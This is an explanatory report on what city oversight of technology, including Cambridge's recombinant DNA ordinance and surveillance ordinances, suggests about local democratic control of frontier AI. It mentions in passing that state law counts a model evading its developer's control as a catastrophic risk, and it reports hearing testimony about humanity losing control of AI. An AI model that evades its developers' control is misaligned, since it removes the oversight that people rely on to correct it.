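# What city oversight of technology can teach about democratic control of frontier AI

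## What cities can regulate, and where frontier AI is made and used

City oversight of technology is the use of municipal powers to control how companies and public agencies build, buy and run technical systems in a city. Cities do this with ordinary tools such as ordinances, permits, zoning maps, contracts and orders to city staff. American cities have used them to regulate genetic research, police cameras, ride-hailing and data centers. Amsterdam and Helsinki publish lists of algorithms that their officials use. In 2026 the New York City Council took up bills aimed at the companies that train the most capable AI models.

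"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. They sell worldwide and may have no office in a city whose residents depend on their products. How much say those residents can have through their city government depends on the city's powers and on which stages of a model's development and use take place where those powers apply.

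### Where a US city gets its powers

The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states and leaves cities out, so a city has only the powers its state gives it. *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces the strictest version of this idea to John F. Dillon, chief justice of Iowa's supreme court, who wrote in 1868 that cities derive their powers wholly from the legislature. Under Dillon's rule, a city may do only what the state has expressly authorized, what that authorization fairly implies, and what is indispensable to the city's purposes. Courts read ambiguous grants of power against the city. The US Supreme Court endorsed the underlying view in 1907, holding that a state may withdraw a city's powers at will.

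Home rule, a grant of power from a state that lets a city legislate on local matters without specific permission, loosened this constraint. Missouri put the first such grant in its constitution in 1875. A grant can give a city the power to act, protection from being overruled by the state, or both. The early model gave cities some of both, but only over "local" affairs, and judges read that word narrowly. Most home rule states now follow a model from 1953, which lets a city legislate about as widely as the state legislature can but also lets the legislature override any city law. A city under this model has wide freedom to regulate a new technology before the state does, but little protection if the state later disagrees.

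Seventeen states, including New York, Massachusetts and Illinois, have also added constitutional clauses that mostly set out how courts should interpret local powers. *Home Rule Reinforcement* finds that these clauses have had moderate success against Dillon's presumption. They do little to stop a legislature from explicitly overriding a city.

Cities regulate private companies mostly under the police power, the general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. States hold this power and pass part of it to cities. One use of it is zoning, in which a city decides what owners may build where and can attach conditions to a permit. Zoning governs land and buildings, so it applies to a data center but not to the software running inside.

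A city that buys a product is a market participant, which frees it from some limits that apply when it regulates. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require its contractors on the Boston Harbor cleanup to follow a labor agreement, because the agency was buying construction work and managing its own project. But that freedom is limited. In 1986 the Court had struck down a Wisconsin law that denied state business to repeat violators of federal labor law, because Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish conduct unrelated to those purchases.

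A city's firmest power is over its own agencies. A mayor can forbid city employees to use a chatbot without regulating the company that makes it. *Cities 101 Delegation of Power*, a primer from the National League of Cities, which represents US municipal governments, notes that states typically give cities the least discretion over finance. A city can therefore have clear authority over a technology but no easy way to pay people who understand it.

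### How a higher government displaces a city's rule

When a city rule ends, it is usually because of preemption, which means that a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law.

Express preemption is the easiest kind to recognize, because it is written into the higher law. The National League of Cities' *Preemption 101* (2020) gives typical wording, such as "exclusive regulatory authority" or "no more stringent than". ChangeLab Solutions' *Fundamentals of Preemption* (2019) uses the example of a state statute that forbids local governments to impose requirements on tobacco sales. Under that statute, a town cannot raise the purchase age to 21.

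Field preemption does not require such wording. A court infers it when the higher government regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for anyone else to do so. Maryland's highest court applied this reasoning to cigars. State law never expressly barred local rules on their sale, but the court found that it covered packaging, sale and distribution so fully that it preempted those rules.

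Conflict preemption arises when nobody can obey both laws at once, or when the lower law obstructs the purpose of the higher one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) cites *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal safety rules had let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a driver sued under state law because her car had no airbag. Although the federal statute's preemption clause did not bar her suit, the Supreme Court blocked it because a duty to install airbags would have taken away the choice that the federal rules were meant to preserve.

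The inferred kinds of preemption leave judges a good deal of discretion, which makes suing attractive to a company that dislikes a city rule. The legal scholar Paul Diller observed in *Intrastate Preemption* (2007) that a preemption challenge is almost certain whenever a city departs from state law in a way that may hurt some businesses.

A legislature can also choose how much to displace. Floor preemption removes weaker state or local laws and leaves stronger ones standing. Congress is considering this choice in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would regulate frontier developers nationally. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) described a clause barring any "State or political subdivision", which includes cities, from placing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. On 19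 November Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline that turns the clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By the end of the month she had not published the full text.

Dutch and Finnish municipalities are better protected, at least on paper, because their national constitutions recognize them. The Dutch constitution leaves municipalities to run their own affairs and also lets national law assign them tasks. A Dutch bylaw must still yield to national law, and the Crown can annul a municipal decision that breaks the law or harms the general interest. Finland's constitution guarantees municipal self-government, and only an act of parliament can give municipalities duties. Neither arrangement gives Amsterdam or Helsinki much power over a frontier developer. European Union law takes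 precedence over both, and the EU's AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models.

### Five stages in a model's life

A frontier model passes through five stages that matter here, and the people and the machines are often in different places.

| Stage | Where the people are | Where the machines are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Researchers and engineers in the developer's offices, heavily concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, with others in cities such as London and New York | Large data centers, often far from the offices: xAI has built in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's partners in Abilene, Texas |
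| Internal use | The same staff, using the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor | The developer's own or rented data centers |
| Public release | The developer's staff, who decide on release, and customers almost anywhere | Data centers in many regions; for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, any computer powerful enough to run a copy |
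| Sale to a government | City officials and employees, who may deal with a software vendor instead of the developer | Usually a cloud company's data center outside the city |
| Use by residents | Residents at home, at work, at school or at a city service counter | A phone or laptop in the city, connected to a distant data center |

The stages overlap. A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and goes on doing so afterwards.

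The first two stages are development, and the last three are deployment. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, makes nearly the same distinction. It counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, except when an outside evaluator receives it for testing (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws).

A law can attach to the place where a company trains its model or to the place where customers use it. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* covers both by requiring a large frontier developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in whole or in part in the state. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reads the frontier laws of California, New York and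 Illinois as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer. It is harder to say whether a city could regulate a developer because city residents use its models, since the city would need its state's permission and must also respect constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce.

### Which models and companies count

Current laws identify frontier AI by the amount of computation used to train it. Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model has broad training data, general output and many possible uses.

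A leading AI chip can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second. A hundred thousand of them at full speed would perform 10^20 a second and reach the threshold in about 12 days. Real training runs take longer because chips do not sustain full speed. Few organizations can assemble that much hardware, and Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above the threshold today. The firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover models that are no longer at the frontier.

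A second test, based on revenue, identifies the companies with the heaviest duties. California defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, uses the same revenue figure in its amended version (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Illinois adopted both numbers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Utah legislators proposed nearly identical thresholds in a bill that died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

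Annual revenue is an awkward proxy because a laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train an extremely capable model and stay under $500 million. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but adds spending criteria. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A third tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. These criteria cover more of the well-funded laboratories, though one with no product might still fall outside both upper tiers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

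### The mismatch

Cities mostly act on the last two stages. They buy AI products, set rules for employees who use them, and respond when residents complain. By then, the product is often already in use, and few cities employ people who could test a model.

Some of the gravest risks can arise before a model has any customers. Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers a developer's building and use of a model as well as its deployment, and one of the listed dangers is a model that evades its developer's control. Thieves can also copy a model's parameters before its release.

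Testimony at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 supported the same point. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had recently left Anthropic, told council members he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, the broadcaster KSAT reported. This was his own judgment, and the report gives no calculation behind it. Morgan Dwyer, who represented OpenAI, also placed the critical decision before training, saying developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control.

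Some of the grave risk arises after the first two stages. A person who wants a model's help with a biological weapon generally needs access to it, so release matters a great deal. The early stages do happen in cities, and San Francisco is home to both OpenAI and Anthropic. But California has closed off local regulation as a response. A floor analysis from the California Legislature lists "preemption of local regulation of frontier models" among the late changes to Senate Bill 53.

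Federal drafts would reinforce the division. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, that act, a House draft that circulated in June 2026, would displace several state duties on developers but leave in place rules that apply after deployment. The FRONTIER Act, according to its July summary, would also leave in place rules for deployers and users, as well as state procurement rules. The summary names only states, so it is unclear whether the procurement exception would protect a city's purchasing rules. In 2002, however, the Supreme Court interpreted a comparable exception, for a state's safety authority over tow trucks, as allowing the state to delegate that authority to its cities.

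### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow involve very different technologies. Four questions make them comparable.

1. Does the city have authority? It needs both the power to pass the rule and some protection against a state or federal law that would displace it.

2. Can the city observe a violation? An inspector can walk into a laboratory or count cameras on a street. A developer's internal use of a model is far harder to see. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, but exempts those reports from its public records law. A city council would not learn of a problem by asking for them.

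3. Can the firm leave cheaply? A company cannot carry a half-built data center to the next county. An engineering team can move across a city line and keep working on the same model, and a vendor can simply decline to bid for a small city's contract.

4. Did the city act before or after adoption? Before adoption, a council can make permission depend on conditions. Once agencies and residents rely on a product, a restriction takes something away from them, and some of them will side with the vendor.

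## Cambridge, Massachusetts, and recombinant DNA research, 1976–77

Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the strongest exception to the pattern of cities acting only after a technology reaches their residents, because it regulated development in the sense used above. In July 1976 its council interrupted research at Harvard and MIT that had not yet produced anything to sell. Seven months later it passed a law that, with revisions, still governs laboratories in the city.

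### Why a laboratory caused alarm

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, often to put a gene from one species into another. In the 1970s biologists hoped to use the technique to learn what individual genes do and to make medicines. Some also worried that bacteria carrying a dangerous new gene might escape and infect people.

The first warnings came from scientists. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues in July 1974 to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria types of resistance they did not already have. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, then discussed what precautions the research needed.

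The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, based its guidelines largely on that discussion. The guidelines graded laboratories by physical containment, from P1 to P4, the strictest, and called for strains of bacteria unlikely to spread to humans. The Press's *One city's concern* (1977) noted that they applied to scientists with federal support but not to industry.

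Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory inside its existing biology building. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, by the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler (2025), the university announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section, in a notice that mentioned a renovation but not recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected. One said he would move his office if the university built the laboratory, and another asked whether visitors might become infected. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, warned that the exhaust would blow toward a daycare center. On 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix* put the dispute on its cover, and the story reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years.

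### The hearings and the moratorium

The council held hearings before overflow crowds on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines, and on 7 July. Both sides of the debate included Nobel laureates. Vellucci asked whether it would be safer to do the work in an isolated P4 laboratory than in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Cambridge Day (2026) reported in an anniversary article that scientists answered in probabilities, which did little to reassure people who wanted to know whether the risk was zero.

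Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had argued against singling out Cambridge because an escaped organism would threaten the whole world. Vellucci presented the risk as local by focusing on sewers and neighbors. That helped him legally as well as politically, since Massachusetts cities had broad powers to prevent threats to public health.

At the second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and a review board. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a contemporary account by the opponents, describes a moratorium on only P3 and P4 experiments, whereas Scheffler describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work. The narrower version is more likely, because the city asked the board only about P3 research. The board later extended the moratorium by three months, according to Gizmodo.

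### The citizen review board

James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the board's members and explained his reasoning in the City of Cambridge's letter of appointment (1976). He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of biologists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and most of them already had an opinion.

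Sullivan picked nine residents instead, all listed in James Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. The city's health commissioner chaired the panel. The other members were a member of a neighborhood committee, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a former mayor, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, an infectious-disease physician, a public health nurse, and Sheldon Krimsky, an urban policy scholar at Tufts University. They were lay people in that none of them did recombinant DNA research, though several knew medicine or public health. Not all of them were neutral, as Krimsky was aligned with Science for the People.

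The members started with the NIH guidelines and extensive material from both sides. They could hire consultants and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' own safety committees. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who later co-founded the company Biogen, hosted them at MIT and explained the planned research, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. Sullivan had given them two months, but they met twice a week for about four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

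Vellucci had demanded a "100 per cent guarantee" of safety. The board ran itself like a jury and used a jury's standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. In its report, dated 21 December 1976, it unanimously supported P3 research with safeguards beyond the NIH's. It left aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering, which probably made agreement easier.

George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the laboratory, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist on the other side, both praised the board's work to The Harvard Crimson. Wald's praise counts for more because the board had decided against him. His praise is decent evidence that lay people can learn enough to judge a narrow technical question competently, though experts' approval doesn't prove the answer was right.

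### The 1977 ordinance

The council adopted the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none on 7 February, with Vellucci in favor. Its most important provision made the NIH guidelines binding on every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. It also added local requirements:

- Every P3 experiment had to use a host organism with at least an EK2 rating, an NIH grade of biological containment. The city prohibited anything that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2.
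- Laboratories had to write a manual of procedures, train all their staff, and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, including in their intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee was to include a representative of the technicians and a community member approved by the city.
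- If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city still had to approve the change.

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close their facilities.

The system nearly lapsed soon afterward. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one, and by the spring of 1979 the committee had lost too many members to function. The repeal came to light in 1980, when Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. Biogen then helped negotiate a revised ordinance, which the council passed 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed. The new version covered large-scale production, and The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that it required annual inspections and health checks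 for employees.

The committee, now called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, still enforces the rules with the city's health department. About 130 biotechnology companies hold permits, according to Cambridge Day. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) keeps the last version of the NIH guidelines in force locally if the NIH ever abolishes them.

### Other cities and Congress

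Berkeley and San Diego also sought to regulate university research, the National Library of Medicine notes. Cambridge Day counts eight other cities and two states that eventually passed laws on DNA research. Scheffler's count is higher, with ninety communities in Greater Boston alone by 2024, because he includes the many towns that acted once companies wanted to build there. Lynn, Massachusetts, joined them in 2022 with an ordinance that adopts the NIH guidelines and creates a local biosafety committee, according to The Daily Item's *Lynn City Council approves rDNA policy* (2022).

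Congress considered national legislation in the late 1970s, and some of the bills would have preempted local rules. None became law, which is partly why Cambridge's stricter terms survived. In the mid-1980s, a consulting firm that was studying toxic chemicals for the US Defense Department sued over a municipal ban on them. The state's highest court upheld the ban and strengthened the legal basis for local powers by finding that federal law did not preempt stricter local health rules.

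### Was the fear misplaced, and did the rules help?

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, came to regret his early support for a moratorium on the research and campaigned against any legislation. Critics can point to drawbacks. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the ordinance forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy.

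Later events also lend support to the critics. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research anywhere. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to sample water from the sewers. Biogen said the organism was not dangerous. Places without Cambridge's extra rules also avoided disaster, so it is hard to credit those rules with preventing one. But nobody could have known this in 1977, and the extra precautions were a modest burden while people found out.

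Defenders also claim that regulation helped build the industry. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the ordinance created a business-friendly environment that anchored biotechnology in Cambridge. The best evidence is the companies' own choices, which Scheffler traces through Biogen's internal documents. A Biogen vice president wrote that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere in the country, but that the battle there was over while nearby communities remained uncertain.

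The Genetics Institute, another early company, faced that uncertainty when it tried to open in Somerville, which had no ordinance. It gave up in 1981 after 200 residents came to a meeting and the aldermen would not issue a permit. It met more opposition in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982, partly because its Boston site had no room for manufacturing. Banks and landlords later asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had obtained approval, because a local dispute could delay an expensive building.

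Harvard and MIT, rather than the ordinance, may explain why biotechnology companies came to Cambridge. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being near the two universities, which in practice meant Cambridge. Lipson and Chalfen (2000), two of the city's health officials, wrote in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* that the universities had attracted many of the laboratories and that other companies had grown out of their faculties. California's industry also grew quickly under looser rules, and Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation.

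The evidence therefore supports only the modest claim that settled rules helped Cambridge compete with its neighbors for companies that already wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. It does not show that Cambridge would have a smaller industry today without the ordinance, but it does count against the prediction that strict local rules must drive an industry out.

### Would the same approach work on frontier AI?

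The Cambridge rule depended on a fixed laboratory, an existing technical standard, a hazard that inspectors could examine, and a university that would not move. A company that trains models in remote data centers only partly meets the first condition and barely meets the others.

Harvard planned to do the risky recombinant DNA research in one building, in the same city as the scientists and the worried neighbors. A data center also stays in one place, but engineers can run it from another state. The city where they work may therefore have no machines to shut down, and the town that hosts the data center can refuse a building permit but not a particular experiment. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a related objection to a proposed national pause on data centers, arguing that the harder task is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops.

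Cambridge also had an existing safety standard to work from, the NIH guidelines, which matched types of experiment to levels of containment. The council could adopt them and tighten a few points. Cities have no comparable standard for deciding what precautions a particular training run needs. The computing threshold in state laws identifies models by size, which is at best a rough guide to danger.

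Inspecting frontier AI would be harder still. When the company Repligen sought approval in 1985, it could show the committee a sealed basement with a 31-inch dam across the doorway. An inspector in a data center would learn almost nothing about what a model could do by looking at racks of computers, and would need the developer's cooperation to test the model.

Harvard could not leave Cambridge, but some of its scientists did. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and Biogen founder, ran important gene-cloning experiments in Britain because he feared delays at home. An AI developer might be as reluctant to leave the Bay Area as Biogen was to settle far from MIT, but it could train its model elsewhere without moving its staff.

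Vellucci's legal argument would also apply poorly to AI, because it relied on the people near the laboratory facing a special risk. If a developer lost control of a model, people living beside the data center would be in about as much danger as everyone else, so Branton's reply to the city would be much stronger for AI than it was for bacteria.

The citizen board is the easiest part to copy. In an op-ed excerpted by MIT News, Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, presents it as a "third path" for AI between reckless acceleration and prohibition. A city could recruit nine residents and give them a hundred hours to study a narrow question about frontier models. But Sullivan's letter gave his board only the right to ask for information, and Harvard had good reason to answer because the council could ban the work. San Francisco could set up a similar board, but California's preemption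 clause would probably prevent the city from turning the board's recommendations into law.

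## Surveillance and facial recognition ordinances and their spread to higher law

Cambridge required scientists to get permission before doing certain experiments. Cambridge and many other American cities now apply a similar rule to their own agencies. Their surveillance ordinances require public notice and a council vote before an agency acquires surveillance technology, such as license plate readers, gunshot detectors or software that monitors social media. Some cities also banned their agencies from using facial recognition, and several states later passed their own limits.

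Police departments used to settle most purchases of surveillance technology internally. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, by the legal scholar Mailyn Fidler (2020), describes how federal programs bypassed local politics and how vendors demanded nondisclosure agreements that kept their products out of court. Federal courts took more than ten years to rule consistently that police needed a warrant to use a Stingray, a device that monitors phones' location and communications data, and by then many departments had one.

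### How approval works

Most surveillance ordinances are based on the American Civil Liberties Union's model bill, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS). The current version is the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024). The national campaign for the bill began in September 2016, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, which counted Boston's ordinance as the 22nd.

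Under the model, the process starts before the city spends anything. An agency needs the council's approval to apply for a grant, borrow equipment, ask vendors for proposals, or put equipment it already owns to a new use. It must first publish a surveillance impact report and a use policy. The report explains how the technology works, what it costs, where the agency would deploy it, and how it might harm civil liberties. The policy lists permitted and prohibited uses and specifies how long the agency may keep the data, who else may see it, and what happens to anyone who breaks the rules.

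Both documents must be online for at least 21 days before a public hearing. The council may approve the request only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no group will bear a disparate impact. Every year afterward, the agency reports on how it used the technology, whom it shared data with, what the public complained about, and what it spent. If the technology no longer meets the standard, the council must end its use or change the policy.

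Under the model legislation, anyone can sue over a violation, and people can ask a court to suppress evidence that police gathered illegally. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, counted only three localities with a suppression remedy.

San Francisco passed its version, the Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), 10–1 in June 2019. It follows the same sequence but makes each use policy an ordinance. The policy must identify the product, including manufacturer and model numbers, or the provider whose services are essential to it. A department needs new approval to use the technology for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location that the policy does not specify. Residents must give the city 30 days to fix a problem before suing.

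San Francisco's ordinance was weaker than the ACLU's model on equipment that departments already had. Under the model, an agency must stop using such equipment if the council has not approved it within 180 days of the agency's submission. San Francisco let departments keep using theirs until the board acted. The ordinance also exempted the district attorney and the sheriff if they certified that a technology was necessary for investigations or prosecutions.

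The very broad definition of surveillance technology covers software that collects or processes information "capable of being associated with" a person or group, subject to a long list of exceptions. San Francisco Public Library's *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2022), for example, covers the system patrons use to reserve computers and print documents.

### Compliance, and how often councils refuse

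Fidler found some form of active oversight in 50 to 60 percent of the 14 localities she studied, within an average of two and a half years of their ordinances passing. Seven were active and four were inactive. Two had passed their ordinances too recently to judge, and she could not verify what Nashville had done. The inactive places tended to be small and may have had nothing to review. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest. They had approved purchases or policies, required revisions, and completed annual reports.

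Fidler was more critical of how cities dealt with vendors. Only three of the 14 localities banned nondisclosure agreements, and two others required agencies to publish them. This was a missed opportunity, because any city can refuse to sign such an agreement.

It is harder to say how often councils refuse a request, and Fidler's article gives no refusal rate. The ACLU's model would require each city to publish yearly counts of approvals, rejections and requests for changes. Those counts would help, but they would miss any purchase that a police chief abandoned to avoid defending it at a hearing. They would also understate a council's influence if it usually approved requests after demanding stricter rules.

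San Francisco has the most detailed evidence on compliance. According to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), the city had established 53 use policies by August 2024, but 31 technologies that predated the ordinance still had none. Of those 31, 22 belonged to the police. The nonprofit Secure Justice warned the city about the missing police policies in June 2023 and sued in July 2024.

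The auditors also checked annual reports on 12 technologies. Departments had submitted all of them on time, but some were useless. In its drone report, the Fire Department said only that it had used the drones according to policy. The police reported the number of gunshot detector alerts but not how many were real. San Jose's equivalent report classified 64 percent of alerts as true and 19 percent as false, which gives a council figures to debate.

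Staffing explains part of the difference. San Francisco assigned one full-time employee to administer the ordinance, while San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team. San Jose also sorts proposals by risk and sends only the riskiest to its council. San Francisco used the same process for a device that anonymously counts people entering a park as for a drone capable of facial recognition. The San Francisco Controller's Office recommended changing the ordinance to allow a risk-based approach, but the board disagreed, partly because city staff said they already took that approach in practice.

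Voters had meanwhile loosened the rules for the police by approving Proposition E in March 2024. Before then, the police could not use a new technology without the board's approval. The measure lets them use one for a year before proposing a policy. Under the amended San Francisco Administrative Code, they can then keep using it unless the board passes an ordinance disapproving the policy.

### Pflugerville and Quincy

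Newer ordinances have followed public anger at Flock Safety, whose cameras read license plates. The city council of Pflugerville, Texas, near Austin, unanimously passed an ordinance called the SAFE Act after canceling its Flock contract. The ordinance covers AI as well as cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*.

A council-appointed commission of residents will review proposed technology and advise staff and elected leaders. High-risk software already in use must also go to the council for approval. City employees may use AI to help with significant decisions, such as permits or code enforcement, but it may not replace their judgment. Facial recognition and social scoring, which rates people on their behavior, are banned unless the council authorizes them.

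The SAFE Act also bars vendors from selling city data or using it for unrelated purposes, including training general-purpose AI models, unless the council expressly approves and the law allows it. This is unusual for a surveillance ordinance because it affects the development of a model as well as its use. The effect on frontier developers is probably tiny, since none of them needs Pflugerville's records to train a competitive model. The city would also struggle to detect a violation, because it cannot inspect a developer's training data. The clause is more useful for protecting residents, whose water use or police records could otherwise end up in a commercial product.

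In Quincy, Massachusetts, the mayor and city council disagreed over who should decide on surveillance contracts. Mayor Tom Koch announced in October 2026 that the city would end its partnership with Flock. On 9 November the council passed an ordinance that gives it greater oversight and requires a public hearing before the city signs a contract with a new surveillance company. The council then overrode Koch's veto, which takes six votes, according to Boston 25 News (2026). The police chief still hopes the city will approve another plate-reading system. Without the ordinance, the mayor could have replaced Flock with another vendor without telling residents first.

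These laws bind only the cities that pass them. Bloomington, Indiana, voted in October to ban license plate readers, but the state police and Indiana University's police, over whom the council has no power, can keep using theirs, according to WFIU News' *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers*.

### Facial recognition bans, from cities to states

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance contained the first ban on facial recognition by a US city. It barred city departments from obtaining, keeping or using the technology or information derived from it. From the start, the ban did not cover private businesses or federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The San Francisco Controller's Office also lists facial recognition software among the technologies exempt for the district attorney and sheriff.

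Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland banned city use of facial recognition in the summer of 2019, and Boston did so in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, also restricted its use by private businesses. Some bans have since been weakened. New Orleans partly reversed its ban in 2022, and in San Francisco, Proposition E allows facial recognition on drones that police use in vehicle pursuits.

Upward diffusion is the adoption by states or nations of policies first tried in cities. Five states passed significant limits on facial recognition in 2020 and 2021, but none passed a complete and permanent ban.

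| State | Main rule | What it allows, or later allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington, 2020 | Agencies must publish an accountability report, take public comment, and have people review important decisions | Agencies can go ahead without a council vote |
| Vermont, 2020 | Police may not use the technology, with a narrow exception, until the legislature authorizes it | A 2021 law allowed searches in cases of child sexual exploitation |
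| Massachusetts, 2020 | Police generally need a court order and must send searches to the state police, the FBI or the motor vehicle registry | The standard for an order is lower than probable cause, and emergencies are exempt |
| Virginia, 2021 | Local and campus police may not use the technology unless a statute authorizes it | A 2022 law authorized many investigative uses, subject to an accuracy test |
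| Maine, 2021 | Most public agencies may not use the technology | Police can request a search when they have probable cause in a serious crime |

Massachusetts is the clearest example of city rules weakening as they spread to state law. Legislators first passed a near-total ban on police use of facial recognition as part of a police reform bill. Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign it, and they settled for requiring police to get a court order. The final law set a minimum standard and left stricter city bans in place.

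Washington's law resembles a surveillance ordinance, except that elected officials do not have to approve anything. An agency has to write a report and hold community meetings. Microsoft, which sold facial recognition at the time, supported the law, and the state senator who sponsored it worked for the company. King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2021, after the state had acted, so in that case influence did not run only from local law to state law.

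### Do city laws help or hinder state laws?

City laws could make a state law more or less likely. State legislators may copy a city law that has worked, or advocates who have won in their own city may stop pushing for a state law. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, call the first a snowball effect and the second a pressure valve. They tested for both in antismoking policy, where cities and states had passed hundreds of comparable laws.

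Their data covered all 50 states and every city with more than 50,000 people, from 1975 to 2000. They examined three kinds of law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. For each year and each kind of law, they calculated the share of a state's population that already lived under a local rule. They then estimated how that share affected the chance that a state without such a law would adopt one that year.

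Once a state adopted one kind of law, it was dropped from the data for that kind, which left 2,256 observations. The estimates also accounted for neighboring states' laws, federal pressure, health and tobacco lobbying, the share of adults who smoked, tobacco production, and the ideology of the state government.

Across all states, Shipan and Volden found no clear effect of local laws. The picture changed when they separated states by how professional their legislatures were, on an index of pay, staff and time in session that runs from 0 to 1. The effect of local coverage on the log-odds of a state law was

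−4.54 + 14.03 × (professionalism score).

City laws made a state less likely to adopt the law if its legislature was part-time (a score below about 0.32) and more likely if it was full-time (a score above that). They relieved pressure on part-time legislatures to act and built momentum in full-time ones. The first effect was stronger in just over half the states.

In a state that paid its legislators nothing, the yearly chance of a state restaurant law fell from 4 percent when local laws covered no one to nearly zero when they covered half the population. In a state that paid legislators $70,000, the same increase in local coverage raised the chance from under 2 percent to more than 16 percent. A likely reason is that well-paid legislators with staff have time to study what cities have done.

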